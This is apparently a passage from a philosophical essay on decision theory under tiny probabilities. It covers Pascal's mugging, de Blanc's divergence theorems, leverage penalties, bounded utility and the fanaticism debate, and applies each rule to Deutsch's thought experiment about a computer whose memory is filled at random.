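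Uncertainty about the program's length weakens the quick reply. Suppose the operator is 99% sure that the relevant share is 2^-500, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 2^-300. Her expected harm is then 1% of 16 million years, or about 160,000 years, and almost all of it comes from the estimate she considers unlikely. She would have to give the 2^-300 estimate a probability below about 2 × 10^-15 to bring the expected harm under one second. Few people could justify being that confident about the length of a program that nobody knows how to write.

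### Pascal's mugging

The operator cannot be certain of the physical limit either, and with unlimited time the expected harm is enormous even for a mind of the size Turing estimated. Suppose that a program of 800 million bits runs a mind in agony once, and we add an instruction to run it *n* times. A typical *n* takes about one more bit to write down each time it doubles, so the share falls roughly as fast as the suffering grows. But some enormous numbers have short descriptions. We can specify 2^1,000,000,000 by giving only the exponent, which has 30 binary digits. If we allow 60 bits for a self-delimiting version of the exponent and another 100 for the instruction, the share is 2^-800,000,160, and multiplying it by the number of runs gives about 2^200,000,000 expected runs.

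Much larger numbers are almost as easy to specify. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. A very small program can compute this number given enough time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, used such numbers in a puzzle called *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The stranger is almost certainly lying. Describing a world in which the threat is real might take as many bits as there are letters in the Bible, which would give that world a prior probability of about 2 to the power of minus that number. But multiplying this probability by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives an unimaginably large expected number of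 deaths. Someone who follows expected value and the universal prior therefore seems bound to pay the five dollars.

*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) argues that the chance that the stranger will kill the people if you do pay cancels the chance that he will kill them if you don't only if the two balance almost perfectly. The stranger's words are at least slightly more likely on one hypothesis than on the other, and with 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even the slightest difference determines whether you should pay.

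He also explains that ordinary large numbers do not create the problem. In Bostrom's version of the mugging, the mugger offers 10^18 days of happiness, and Yudkowsky is willing to give the offer a probability below one in 10^18. If the stranger offers to save a googol (10^100) lives, we can answer that a world with such a stranger takes more than 332 bits to describe, which puts its probability below about 2^-332, or one in 10^100. This answer fails for a googolplex, 10 to the power of a googol, because the description would have to be roughly a googol bits long.

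The operator of Deutsch's computer faces this problem even without a stranger, as long as she gives some probability to the hypothesis that physics allows 3↑↑↑3 operations and that a random program could use them to make minds suffer. The same hypothesis affects every other choice she could make, including leaving the switch alone, because somebody with that much computation might respond to that choice instead.

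### De Blanc's convergence theorems

Pascal's mugging concerns one outcome with an enormous product. To calculate an expected value, we have to add up all the outcomes, and the sum may not exist. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), the mathematician Peter de Blanc considers an agent who has tried some inputs to an unknown environment and wonders what a new input will do. He assumes that:

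- the agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the observations so far,
- each of these has a probability above some positive floor that a program can calculate from the hypothesis's number in a list of all programs,
- the size of the agent's utility, whether positive or negative, is at least as large as some computable function that grows without limit.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of the new input is undefined. The proof uses a number B(*j*), the largest output that any program up to number *j* in the list gives for the new input. B cannot stay below any computable function forever. If it did, somebody could write a program that finds its own number, calculates the function at that number, and outputs a larger value, which would contradict the definition of B.

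For each *j*, de Blanc converts the program that outputs B(*j*) into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has seen, but predicts that the new input will lead to an outcome whose utility is at least B(*j*) in size. Because the conversion is mechanical, the floor on probabilities ensures that the hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/*q*(*j*), where *q* is a computable function. Since B(*j*) is at least as large as *q*(*j*) for infinitely many *j*, infinitely many terms of the sum have a size of one or more. The sum therefore cannot converge to a finite value, because that would require its terms to shrink towards zero.

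The theorem rules out two repairs. One is to penalise length more steeply by giving a program of *n* bits a weight of 2^-2^*n* instead of 2^-*n*, but this is still a computable floor. The other is to count each extra victim for less than the last, so that harm grows only with the logarithm of their number. This also fails, because the logarithm has no upper limit and B outgrows any computable penalty. According to de Blanc, a computable utility function has well-defined expected values in this setting only if it is bounded.

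His second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and perceives, and whose utility depends on its whole infinite sequence of perceptions. Utility is "computably unbounded from above" if a program can find finite beginnings of such sequences that guarantee at least any chosen amount of utility. The expected utility of every policy is then either undefined or infinite at every stage. The environments in the proof do not respond to the agent's actions, so no policy avoids them. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, as it is for somebody who counts both joys and torments without limit, expected utility is undefined.

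De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid this problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility function could be bounded, be uncomputable, or depend on something other than perceptions. For example, Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and if the utility of a sequence of perceptions is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility has no upper limit but every policy has a finite expected utility. De Blanc thinks perhaps his most questionable assumption is that utility depends on perceptions, since people care about their families and not just about seeing them.

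The assumption fails for Deutsch's operator, who worries about victims in branches she will never see, so the theorem does not apply to her directly. Her sum still diverges if she counts every victim equally and puts no limit on running time. Programs that run a tortured mind 2^*m* times need only about 2 × log2 *m* extra bits, so the product of their measure and the suffering they produce grows without limit as *m* increases.

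### Bounded harm and slow programs

The calculation works again if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. If nothing can be worse than 10^50 seconds of agony, for example, any program longer than 166 bits has an expected harm of less than one second of agony, however much suffering physics allows. Savage's axioms for rational preference, which Deutsch adapted to many-worlds, imply that utility is bounded.

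More recent work on universal agents uses a similar restriction. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that predicts with a universal prior, so that it can have aims other than maximising rewards. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Because the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step, any continuous utility function is also bounded.

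The drawback of a limit is that once an outcome is close to the worst possible, another billion victims make it barely any worse. In a universe that already contained that much suffering, even deliberate torture would hardly matter. Still, some people have independent reasons for not counting each life separately. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* describes a case in which we can save only one of two people, Alice or Bob, and then learn that a copy of Alice is safely on her way to a distant planet. The essay treats this as a reason to save Bob, since he would lose his only life. But such cases support giving less weight to copies of the same person, not to a billion different victims.

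A speed prior removes the problem in another way. Suppose a program *p* that runs for *t* steps has a weight of 2^-|*p*| / *t* and causes at most *a* units of suffering per step. Its suffering times its weight is then at most *a* × 2^-|*p*|, however long it runs. By the Kraft inequality, the sum over all self-delimiting programs is at most *a*. De Blanc's first theorem does not apply because these weights have no computable positive lower bound, since running times can grow faster than any computable function.

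In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky calls a penalty on time and memory a hack that solves the problem, and asks whether such a penalty is true. A galaxy takes far more computation than a backdrop painted with points of light, so a strong penalty would favour the backdrop. The penalty would also count against the many-worlds interpretation, which requires vast computation, and so against a premise of Deutsch's thought experiment. Adopting a speed prior only to make expected values finite is a choice about how to make decisions, and gives us no reason to believe that long computations are rare.

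### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different solution in a comment on the original mugging. His suggestion, quoted in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik, 2016), is that it should be improbable that any random person can affect so many others, even though a world in which many people get hurt need not be improbable in itself. If one person controls the fate of *N* people, those *N* people cannot all have the same control over each other, so a person picked at random has a chance of at most about 1/*N* of being in control.

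Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty*. It makes the number in the threat irrelevant, because if the probability that you can save *N* people is *k*/*N*, for some constant *k*, the expected number of lives you save is *k* whatever *N* is. Tomasik justifies the penalty by arguing that a world with enough computing power for 3↑↑↑↑3 people would probably also contain astronomical numbers of people who face liars, pranks and hallucinations, so almost everybody in your position would be dealing with a fake mugger.

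A critic, ArisKatsaris, objected that this treats "person" as a basic category of nature. Tomasik avoids the problem by counting only exact copies of your decision process, meaning structures that receive the same inputs as you and make the same choices. The argument then depends only on the claim that most of these copies face a fake threat.

Yudkowsky's main objection to the penalty is that it can make evidence useless. Suppose the mugger opens a fiery hole in the sky to demonstrate his powers and offers to save a googolplex of people. With a prior of one in a googolplex, you would need about a googol bits of evidence to believe him, and no brain can take in that much. You would also have to reject a simple physical theory that perfectly fitted every telescope observation if it implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people.

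Part of the answer is that you can act on evidence without believing the claim. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is telling the truth, the expected number of lives rises from *k* to a billion times *k*, and you might reasonably pay the five dollars. Yudkowsky is uneasy about someone who pays while still thinking it practically impossible that the payment will do any good. He would prefer to conclude that his prior had been wrong.

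The penalty causes no such trouble for ordinary large numbers. Yudkowsky estimates that if people on Earth can influence 10^80 centuries of future life, their position has a prior probability of about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send the brain about a megabit every second. By the same reasoning, the penalty hardly affects the calculation with 10^105 seconds of agony, because the operator has plenty of evidence that she is a person on Earth standing at a switch.

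Even with a leverage penalty, the sum may diverge. If the probability of saving *N* people is 1/*N* for every *N*, each *N* contributes one expected life, so the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual complexity penalty. Each *N* then contributes about 2^-K(*N*), and the sum of these contributions is finite.

*More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* argues that the leverage penalty does not help somebody who chooses one policy for all her copies. Suppose there may be *N* copies of you, one of whom meets a mugger who can really kill the rest. Paying looks worthwhile. But a world with *N* copies and only fake muggers is more likely, and there a policy of paying wastes a great deal of money. There may also be *N*^2 copies, *N* of whom meet real muggers, which makes paying look worthwhile again. Each larger world reverses the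 conclusion, so the total never converges, like the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. According to the essay, the leverage penalty gives no reason to expect a finite population, and with an infinite expected population the total remains undefined.

According to the essay, one version of the penalty does work. In it, all of reality has a finite total measure, and each experience counts in proportion to its share. Suppose the total is one and no experience is worse than a million units per unit of measure. The total disvalue cannot exceed a million, however many people there are. UDASSA has this property if pain has a maximum intensity, because the weights of all observer-moments add up to at most one. If we weight only worlds and count everybody in them fully, the number of people can grow faster than the weights shrink. Yudkowsky's combined penalty is similar to UDASSA's weighting, since he pictures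 each world as having a limited amount of reality to divide among its parts.

This gives people who multiply suffering by measure a reason to do so for experiences as well as for worlds. It does not show that reality has such a measure. According to the essay, that is far from certain, and there is no reason to care less about somebody merely because an arbitrary measure assigns them a small share.

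### Happy minds

Deutsch's three answers leave out the possibility that switching the computer on does good. Random memory contents include happy minds as well as suffering ones, and someone who adds up value would subtract the happiness from the suffering. This affects the sign of the total more than its size, unless the two almost cancel. For example, if there is half as much happiness as suffering, the net suffering is half the total suffering, a difference of one bit.

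Small differences in program length can determine whether the total value, weighted by measure, is positive or negative. If happy minds take ten more bits to specify than equally intense suffering ones, suffering has about a thousand times as much measure.

One of Deutsch's readers argued from experience that suffering would outweigh happiness. Pain generally feels more intense than pleasure, and a terrible event can cause lifelong trauma, whereas a wonderful one rarely has such a strong effect. The reader also expected random surroundings to be so hostile that anything in the memory resembling a person would probably fall apart within a fraction of a second. That is a good reason to expect few long and happy lives, but a mind that disappears so quickly may not have time to suffer much either. The argument about surroundings also has little bearing on the simplest minds, which might not need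 any particular surroundings.

Another reader thought most possible minds would vote to exist. Such a vote would not measure the balance of happiness and suffering, because someone in agony and someone mildly content would each have one vote.

Carl Shulman (2012) makes the most detailed case for symmetry between pain and pleasure in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* He imagines computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible for each unit of energy, and other hardware that does the same for pain. By default, he expects the two to be equally efficient, because both feelings require similar memory, reflection and decision-making. Human pain may be more intense than human pleasure because a deadly injury reduces an animal's expected offspring far more than one act of sex can increase them. Designers of artificial minds would not have to copy this asymmetry.

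Gwern, commenting on the post, objected that pain should be easier to produce than pleasure because far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Stimulating the right nerves causes horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman answered that evolution attached pain to bodily damage because this was useful, and an artificial mind could attach it to something else. Gwern then pointed out that a mind with accurate information about the world can be satisfied only if the world is as it wants, which usually takes more order. This argument is stronger for minds that deal with the outside world than for a program in a sealed memory, whose perceptions need not be accurate.

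Knutsson (2017) doubts that asking whether pleasure and pain are equally efficient has a clear meaning. We would need a unit of each, just as we would to compare how much energy fear and pride use. One proposal is to count the smallest differences that a subject can notice, but a machine designed to produce as many of these as possible might not seem to be suffering especially badly. Knutsson also notes that Shulman leaves out how hard it is to create the hardware and software, which might be easier for pain.

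That omission matters most for random programs, whose measure depends on how many bits it takes to specify a mind, not on how much energy the mind uses. Shulman's reasoning may still partly carry over. If a program represents good and bad events as positive and negative numbers, reversing a sign might turn a happy mind into a suffering one without making the program longer.

It is less clear that such a reversal would exchange pleasure for pain. Wyeth and Hutter describe a simple agent that can take a safe reward of 1 at each step, or a reward of 2 with a 50% risk that everything ends. With later rewards counting for less, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe one. If we make the rewards negative, the values become −1 and −2/3, so the agent chooses the risky one. It then behaves like someone who wants to escape life. The sign of the rewards therefore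 affects behaviour, at least for agents that can end their existence, but this does not show that the agent feels anything.

Some people deny that welfare can be positive. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* considers the view that we mainly act to satisfy needs, so that no pleasure lies beyond perfect contentment. Some Epicureans similarly held that pleasure reaches its limit when pain is absent. On such views, happy minds could never make up for suffering ones, and the net welfare of random programs would be zero at best.

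Programs that escape the machine raise the question again on a larger scale. Another commenter on Shulman's post expected competition to favour systems that reproduce over systems that fill space with pleasure or pain. The commenter also thought that large amounts of pleasure and pain would tend to occur together, because a group that wants to create pleasure gives its rivals a reason to threaten torture. If most escaped programs would cause neither, the expected harm is smaller than the earlier figure. If only one in every 2^50 takeovers led to agony, the break-even length would drop from 349 bits to 299.

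## Decision rules for outcomes of tiny measure

We can compare the rules for Deutsch's switch by applying them to two cases. In both, a program that escapes from the computer causes 10^105 seconds of agony. The share of memory contents that do this is 2^-300 in the 300-bit case and 2^-500 in the 500-bit case, so the expected harm is about 16 million years of agony in the first and 3 × 10^-46 seconds in the second. Suppose satisfying the operator's curiosity about what will happen is worth as much as preventing one second of agony. If she goes by expected value, she leaves the switch alone in the 300-bit case and presses it in the 500-bit case.

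Many people will find the 300-bit verdict hard to accept. A share of 2^-300 is about 5 × 10^-91, so if there is only one world, she gives up a guaranteed benefit to avoid something that will almost certainly never happen.

### Expected value without limit

The usual argument for choosing by expected value is that it works in the long run. If someone makes the same choice often enough, with independent results, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. Many people also think value has no limit. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that for a utilitarian, improving *n* lives is *n* times as good as improving one.

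Together, these views lead to fanaticism. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, defines a positive and a negative form:

- Positive fanaticism: for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some finite good so large that having it with that probability is better than having the first good for certain.
- Negative fanaticism: for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is some finite loss so large that it is better to accept the first loss for certain than to risk the larger one with that probability.

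The St Petersburg gamble is a problem for fanatics. A ticket yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected value, so the ticket has infinite expected value and is better than any amount it can yield. If it yields 1,024 units, its owner should want to exchange them for a new ticket, and the same is true of every other outcome. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory, including those that don't use expected values, either has a gamble like this or violates the principle that one act is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

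Fanatics also tend to prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They can either build a finite utopia or look for a way to create infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search for as long as they had any doubt that infinite value was impossible.

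### Fifty thousand trades

Rejecting fanaticism also has drawbacks. In Beckstead and Thomas's main example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999^2, and so on.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability |
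|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 × 10^-22 |

Each trade looks excellent, because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability of winning it by only 0.1%. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. But anyone who makes all the trades will almost certainly die that night.

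The exact numbers do not matter. The devil can lower the probability by less each time, increase the prize by more, and continue until the probability is as small as he likes. We therefore have to accept one of three conclusions:

1. *Recklessness*: any sure good, however large, is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some larger finite good. This is almost the same as positive fanaticism.
2. *Timidity*: at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability.
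3. *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity. A well-known problem with doing so is that a person who prefers each ticket to the one before, but prefers the first to the last, would pay for every trade and then pay again to get the first ticket back.

Timidity has a less obvious problem. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 0.1 chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A timid theory might imply that no number of lives saved with a probability of 0.099 would be better than this. Now suppose we adjust the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives if it works, but has a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. That seems much better. A second adjustment changes the numbers to 100,000 and 998. After 1,000 adjustments, we have a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1,003 lives, and the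 machine saves nobody if it fails. Each adjustment multiplied the likely result by ten and lost at most one life, so it is hard to see which one we should have rejected.

The same choice arises for suffering. A person who is timid about suffering sometimes accepts vastly more of it to make it very slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than timidity about good outcomes.

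However, the paradox does not show that the operator should leave the switch alone in the 300-bit case. Lowering the probability from 1 to 2^-300 in steps of 0.1% takes about 208,000 steps. If the suffering grows tenfold at each step, it ends at 10^208,000 seconds, far above our assumed physical limit of 10^105. To stay within the limit, the suffering can grow by only about 0.12% per step. Someone can reject timidity and still doubt that 0.12% more suffering always outweighs a 0.1% drop in its probability.

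### Bounded utility

Under expected utility theory, an outcome's utility increases with its value, but not necessarily in proportion, and an act is worth its expected utility. If utility has an upper and a lower limit, we avoid both forms of fanaticism, and no gamble is better than every one of its possible outcomes. For example, if no outcome can count for more than 10^50 seconds of agony, the expected harm in the 300-bit case is at most 5 × 10^-41 seconds, and the operator presses the switch. She would leave it alone only if the limit were above about 2 × 10^90 seconds. Expected utility theory does not determine where the limit should be.

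A limit also leads to strange choices with ordinary probabilities. Suppose that 10^10 extra years of happy life already come very close to the upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10^10 years of happy life | One hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10^80 years of happy life | One hour and one second of misery |

Bet A comes out better because the extra second of misery matters more than the extra 10^80 years. The opposite mistake occurs with suffering, where someone close to the lower limit would accept a one-half chance of vastly more agony in exchange for a one-half chance of one more pleasant second.

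Bounded utility can still favor some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was horrible. If the past was good, utility is already close to its upper limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true may therefore be better than one that helps everyone only if it is false.

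Caution about risk does not remove the need for a limit on utility. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a function *r* adjusts the probabilities, so an outcome of utility *u* and probability *p* counts as *r*(*p*) × *u* when the only other possible outcome has utility zero. If *r*(2^-300) is above zero and utility has no limit, a large enough outcome with probability 2^-300 still outweighs everything else.

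### Ignoring small probabilities

Under small-probability discounting, the operator chooses a threshold, such as one in ten billion, and treats any less probable outcome as having probability zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it. In one world, the probability of agony is far below the threshold in both of our cases, so the operator presses the switch in both.

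Smith argues that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, but that any usable rule must allow a margin of error because nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision. He concludes that we may also ignore outcomes whose probabilities are within some small distance ε of zero. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, objects that this new rule would need its own margin of error. If we may ignore outcomes with probabilities below ε, the same reasoning would let us ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all outcomes.

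Smith's preferred version does not rule out fanaticism. According to Wilkinson, when a choice has finitely many possible outcomes, Smith sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely one. A memory of *N* bits has finitely many possible contents, so this version requires the operator to consider all of them.

Monton argues that we live only once and make too few choices in one life to expect a very long shot to succeed, so a person who cares how her life actually goes has little reason to accept one. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life but weaker for moral choices, because many people make such choices and their results can average out. Wilkinson's reply is weak for the switch, because about 2 × 10^90 operators would have to press it before we should expect one 300-bit disaster.

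Wilkinson also doubts the intuition that we may ignore small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in 1,000,000. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings show that people often ignore probabilities they should take seriously, but they don't show that people should take a probability as small as 2^-300 seriously.

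### How to group the outcomes

Small-probability discounting also gives different results depending on what we count as a single outcome. Beckstead and Thomas consider a one-half chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in enormously many slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If we count each way as a separate outcome, we ignore all of them and treat the chance as worthless.

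The same happens with Deutsch's memory. Each possible content of a 1,000-bit memory has a probability of 2^-1,000, or about 10^-301. An operator who applies her threshold to each content separately ignores the ones that cause agony, but she also ignores the harmless ones and has nothing left to compare. If she sorts the contents by whether they cause agony, she ignores only the agony. If she groups the agony with every other way her day could go badly, the group's probability is well above the threshold, so she ignores nothing.

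Grouping choices causes a similar problem. Suppose a different machine has one chance in 100 billion of causing a disaster, and 1,000 laboratories each switch one on. If the rule is to ignore risks below one in ten billion, each operator may ignore this one. But the total risk is one in 100 million, so a government deciding for all the laboratories must consider it.

Beckstead and Thomas propose *tail discounting* to solve the problem of grouping outcomes. The operator ranks an act's outcomes from worst to best, then sets aside the worst and the best, each group up to a combined probability equal to the threshold. She compares acts by the expected value of what remains and uses the outcomes she set aside only to break ties. The result no longer depends on how finely she describes the memory contents. If only a 2^-300 share of the contents cause agony, she sets that agony aside. But if every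 physical operation involves a little suffering, nearly all contents cause some, and she has to count it.

Tail discounting still has a sharp threshold, so a 10^105-second agony with a probability just below it counts for less than a one-second agony with a probability just above it. Beckstead and Thomas also note that if the threshold is 0.00001 and value has no limit, someone must still give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one. That is hardly less objectionable than doing so for a 0.00001 chance.

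### Stochastic dominance and the rest of the universe

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has defended a more permissive rule, which Wilkinson and Russell both discuss. It allows us to choose any act that no alternative *stochastically dominates*. One act stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it has a higher chance. Suppose act A gives a value of 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0, while act B gives 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. B dominates A because it has a 2/3 chance of reaching at least 1, compared with 1/2 for A, and a 1/3 chance of reaching 2, compared with none for A.

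This rule is hard to object to, but it often doesn't settle a choice. Pressing Deutsch's switch raises the chance of a slightly good result but also raises the chance of agony. Neither option dominates the other, so the operator may do either, even in the 300-bit case.

That can change when we include everything else of value in the universe. Suppose the operator's uncertainty about the total follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with thick tails, whose width corresponds to 10^91 seconds of agony. Pressing the switch improves the total by one second's worth, which raises the chance of reaching any given total near the centre of the curve by about 3 × 10^-92. The risk of disaster lowers that chance by about half of 2^-300, or 2.5 × 10^-91, which is about eight times as much. The risk outweighs the benefit at every other total too, so leaving the switch alone dominates. In the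 500-bit case, the risk lowers the chance by only about 1.5 × 10^-151, so pressing dominates.

With enough background uncertainty, Tarsney's rule gives the same verdicts as expected value. Tarsney argues that we are often this uncertain, because we do not know how many inhabited planets there are. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney's argument covers probabilities down to one in a billion, and probably much lower ones.

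The 300-bit case needs far more uncertainty than that. If ten billion people spent a billion years in constant agony, they would suffer for about 3 × 10^26 seconds. Reaching 10^91 seconds would take about 3 × 10^64 such planets. The observable universe has about 10^80 hydrogen atoms, which is less than a grain of sand's worth of atoms per planet, so the operator would have to be uncertain about regions far beyond what we can observe. Leaving the switch alone also can't dominate if she is sure that the total has a maximum, because only pressing could improve on that maximum by one second's worth.

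### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson defends fanaticism without assuming expected value theory. His first argument is a series of trades like the devil's. His second relies on Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying all the values in a choice by the same number should not change which option is better. Suppose someone thinks that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving enough lives is better than saving one life for certain, but that no such chance is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, however many lives it might save. Multiplying the values in the first comparison by 1,000 changes the person's preference, which violates the principle.

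To avoid this, the person could say that a one-in-a-trillion chance of any good, however large, is never better than the smallest certain good. But then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no good at the lower probability is better than the smallest good at the higher one. Wilkinson finds such sensitivity to tiny differences in probability absurd.

His next argument is that what happened in ancient Egypt should not affect our choices today if we cannot change it. Bounded utility violates this principle because a large amount of past value can bring the world close to the limit and make later improvements almost worthless. Small-probability discounting avoids this version of the problem, because adding the same value to every outcome doesn't change the outcomes' probabilities. But background uncertainty can make one option stochastically dominate another,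 so anyone who rejects fanaticism and accepts stochastic dominance must sometimes let their *uncertainty* about ancient Egypt affect which option they judge better.

Wilkinson's last argument concerns the Indus Valley Civilization, which existed from about 3300 to 1300 BCE. Suppose an operator who rejects fanaticism would press the switch in the 300-bit case if she knew the value of everything else that ever happened. She knows all of it except what happened in the Indus Valley. Suppose also that this leaves her uncertain enough that leaving the switch alone dominates pressing it. She could spend years on excavations to remove the uncertainty. She already knows that she would be willing to press the switch whatever she found, but she has to leave it alone until she does the research. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

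Russell responds by showing that the principles behind such arguments also cause problems for fanatics. One is Separability: if one option is better than another, it remains better when we add the same uncertain background to both. Suppose we toss a coin until it lands heads, and lottery W creates 2 happy lives if this takes one toss, 4 if two, 8 if three, and so on. We also toss a separate bonus coin to decide the results of two other lotteries, X and Y.

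| Bonus coin | W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | *w* | 1 | 2*w* − 1 | 2*w* |
| Tails | *w* | 2*w* − 1 | 1 | 2*w* |

X creates 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on, each one life fewer than W creates with the same probability. The same is true of Y, so W stochastically dominates both. Separability then implies that running W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than running X here and Y there. But the total number of lives is 2*w* in both cases, however the coins land. So if only the number of happy lives matters, Separability contradicts stochastic dominance.

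Separability can be restricted to options with finitely many possible outcomes. This restricted form avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. It would apply to Deutsch's memory, which has finitely many possible contents. But Russell sees no obvious reason to accept the restricted form that is not also a reason to accept the unrestricted one.

The argument about the Indus Valley relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection. It says that one option is not better than another now if it would not be better once we learned the answer to some question, whatever the answer was. Fanatics violate this principle as well. Suppose B is a St Petersburg ticket, and A is a separate ticket with the same probabilities but with each possible prize one unit smaller. B dominates A, so B is better now. But whatever prize a fanatic learns that B pays, she will then prefer A, whose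 prize is still unknown, because A is better than any finite amount.

Russell concludes only that every consistent view is very strange, not that fanaticism is false. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, answers that the premises of the argument about Egypt can still be defended. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, distinguishes denying fanaticism from anti-fanaticism, the view that we should not give up sure goods for tiny chances of vastly greater ones. He argues that fully general anti-fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome can be made better or worse. Someone who accepts neither fanaticism nor anti-fanaticism could say that the operator may press the switch or leave it alone.

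*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds more radically to Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, arguing that we can do without formal decision theory where it leads to bad results, as people did for most of history. The operator would then not need to choose a theory, but she would still have to decide whether to press the switch.

### Improbable in one world, certain in many

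So far we have assumed that the agony has a small *probability*. Under the many-worlds interpretation, it certainly happens, but in branches with a small weight. If the operator wants to use a threshold rule to ignore it, she first has to explain why the rule should treat a small weight like a small probability.

Monton's argument does not provide that explanation. If there is only one world, the operator can expect to live her whole life without anyone suffering because of the switch. If there are many, somebody suffers as soon as she presses it, and all the good and bad results occur together instead of averaging out over time. Smith's argument does not help much either. The equal settings of the randomiser give each memory content a weight of exactly 2^-*N*, so the weight needs no margin of error. We are uncertain instead about how many of the contents suffer.

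The operator can't treat small branch weights as zero and still rely on Deutsch and Wallace's argument that a rational agent uses branch weights as probabilities. Their assumptions imply that she should multiply each value by its weight, however small the weight is. If she treats small weights as zero, she rejects the conclusion that allowed her to use weights as probabilities.

She also has to measure weights relative to her own branch at the moment of choice. Measured from the distant past, her branch has a tiny weight because of all the quantum events since then. If she ignored every branch below a fixed weight on that measure, she would have to ignore her own future, including any pain in it. The grouping problem is similar, since a fine enough division of reality puts everything below the threshold.

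### Applying the rules

The next table shows what each rule implies about pressing the switch. In the many-worlds columns, the agony certainly happens, and its amount is its size times its branch weight. The threshold is one in ten billion, and the limit on utility is 10^50 seconds of agony.

| Rule | One world, 300 bits | One world, 500 bits | Many worlds, 300 bits | Many worlds, 500 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
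| Expected value without limit | Leave | Press | Leave | Press |
| Bounded utility | Press | Press | Leave | Press |
| Small-probability discounting, agony as one group | Press | Press | Leave | Press |
| Small-probability discounting, content by content | No verdict | No verdict | Leave | Press |
| Tail discounting | Press | Press | Leave | Press |
| Stochastic dominance, no background uncertainty | Either | Either | Leave | Press |
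| Stochastic dominance, background width of 10^91 seconds | Leave | Press | Leave | Press |

The rules give different verdicts on the 300-bit case in one world but the same verdict in the many-worlds columns, because they differ only in how they handle uncertainty. If the operator is certain that pressing will add 16 million years of agony, measured by weight, and she gains only one second's worth of benefit, pressing is the worse option under every rule. A limit on utility doesn't change this, because more suffering is still worse than less.

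If she treats branch weight as probability instead, the one-world verdicts apply to many worlds too. For bounded utility, the two cases differ in whether she applies the limit before or after multiplying by the weight. If she limits the harm in each branch first, the 300-bit agony counts as at most 5 × 10^-41 seconds. If she multiplies first, it counts as 16 million years, far below the limit. If she gives the victims full weight and counts her own benefit only once, she leaves the switch alone in both cases.

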